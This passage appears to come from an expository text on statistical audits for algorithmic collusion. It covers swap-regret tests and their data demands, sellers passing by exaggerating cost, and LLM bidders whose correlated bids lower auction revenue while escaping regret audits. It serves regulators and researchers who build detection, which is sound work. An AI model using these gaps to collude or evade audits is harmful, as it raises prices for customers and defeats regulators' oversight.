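A regulator or platform may have records of an agent's deals but no copy of the agent. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical audit that works from such records to detect pricing algorithms that keep prices high together without an explicit agreement. The audit uses swap regret to test whether a seller is close to best-responding to the market it faces.

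For each round, the log must contain the price, the quantity sold, and the probability the algorithm gave to each possible price. The auditor estimates sales at other prices by weighting the logged sales, as in the retest from logged deals. This works only if the algorithm occasionally tries every price. If there are ten possible prices and the highest is 1, choosing at random often enough to give each price a probability of at least 1% can add as much as 0.1 to the algorithm's regret.

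The auditor sets a target level of regret and passes a seller if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most twice the target. With enough data, sellers below the target almost always pass and sellers above twice the target almost always fail. For *k* possible prices, the highest of which is 1, a margin of error *e* takes

*T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k/e)² × (1/π + 1)²*

rounds, where *α* is the permitted chance of error and *π* is the smallest probability of any price. With ten prices, a margin of 0.05, an error chance of 5% and a *π* of 1%, this is about 6.8 billion rounds. If the seller chooses all ten prices with equal probability, it is still about 80 million. The formula covers the worst case, but few negotiators will ever produce that much data. Haggling over several rounds makes matters worse, because *k* would then have to count whole strategies.

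Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that a seller try every price. For prices the seller never used, their audit assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest. A competitive seller can then pass without trying every price, but it may fail if its log leaves too much uncertain. They acknowledge that the audit suits markets with very frequent transactions.

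An auditor who doesn't know a seller's cost can fail to detect that the seller is exaggerating it. This matters especially for negotiation, because exaggerating one's cost is the kind of misreport that a best-response learner looks for. The auditor assumes whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best. Suppose buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1. A seller with a cost of 0.2 has a best price of 0.6, but it charges 0.7, which would be the best price if its cost were 0.4. The seller passes if the auditor considers 0.4 plausible. A developer who states the agent's cost in its prompt can avoid this problem by auditing against the stated cost.

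The audit can also identify the wrong party. In the earlier 1,000-round game, the optimizer who switches from Top to Bottom has no swap regret, because replacing either action with the other wherever it was played would not have raised its payoff. Its victim has swap regret of about 0.5 per round. An audit would pass the manipulator and fail the victim, although the victim's result would still show that something was wrong. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions auditing ordinary regret as an alternative, but both players in this game would pass that audit.

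Even auditing both sides for swap regret can miss manipulation. In the pricing example, where the buyer always bids 0.4, the buyer's and seller's only regret comes from the missed first sale, so both pass the audit if the relationship is long.

Repeated policy regret could be used instead and would count the reactions, but Hartline, Long and Zhang regard algorithms that minimise it as problematic for pricing. Two sellers who anticipate each other's retaliation can keep prices high, just as two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating. The right measure therefore depends on who the parties are, because cooperation between competing sellers harms their customers, while cooperation between a buyer and a seller may benefit both.

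Agents built on the same model can harm the other side without communicating. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twenty language models as bidders, each with three prompts. After controlling for information visible to everyone, they found a correlation of 0.053 between bids from the same model and almost none between bids from different models. When bids rise and fall together, the highest bid is lower on average. For two bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest averages 2/3 if they are independent and 1/2 if they always match. The measured correlation is far weaker than a perfect match, so it would reduce revenue much less.

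An auditor cannot detect this pattern by examining one agent's bids alone, because their distribution does not change. Xu and colleagues argue that a regret audit may miss it too. If honest bids vary randomly, the auditor has to tolerate some regret, and in their simulations the correlated bidders had no more regret than honest ones. They have not proved that this holds in general. An auditor can compare bids across agents, but honest bidders' bids may also be correlated, as Xu and colleagues found in 77,684 bids from auctions on the Ethereum network.

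*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) considers an auditor who can query frozen pricing algorithms for their response to any recent prices. The auditor draws a graph with an arrow from each combination of prices to the one that would follow. If a price cut leads to a period of punishment and then back to high prices, that pattern suggests collusion. In simulations of Q-learning sellers, some features of these graphs were strongly correlated with a standard measure of collusive profit. The method could expose retaliation that never appears in a log because nobody provokes it. However, the graph describes only the frozen versions, so the auditor has to draw it again after an update.
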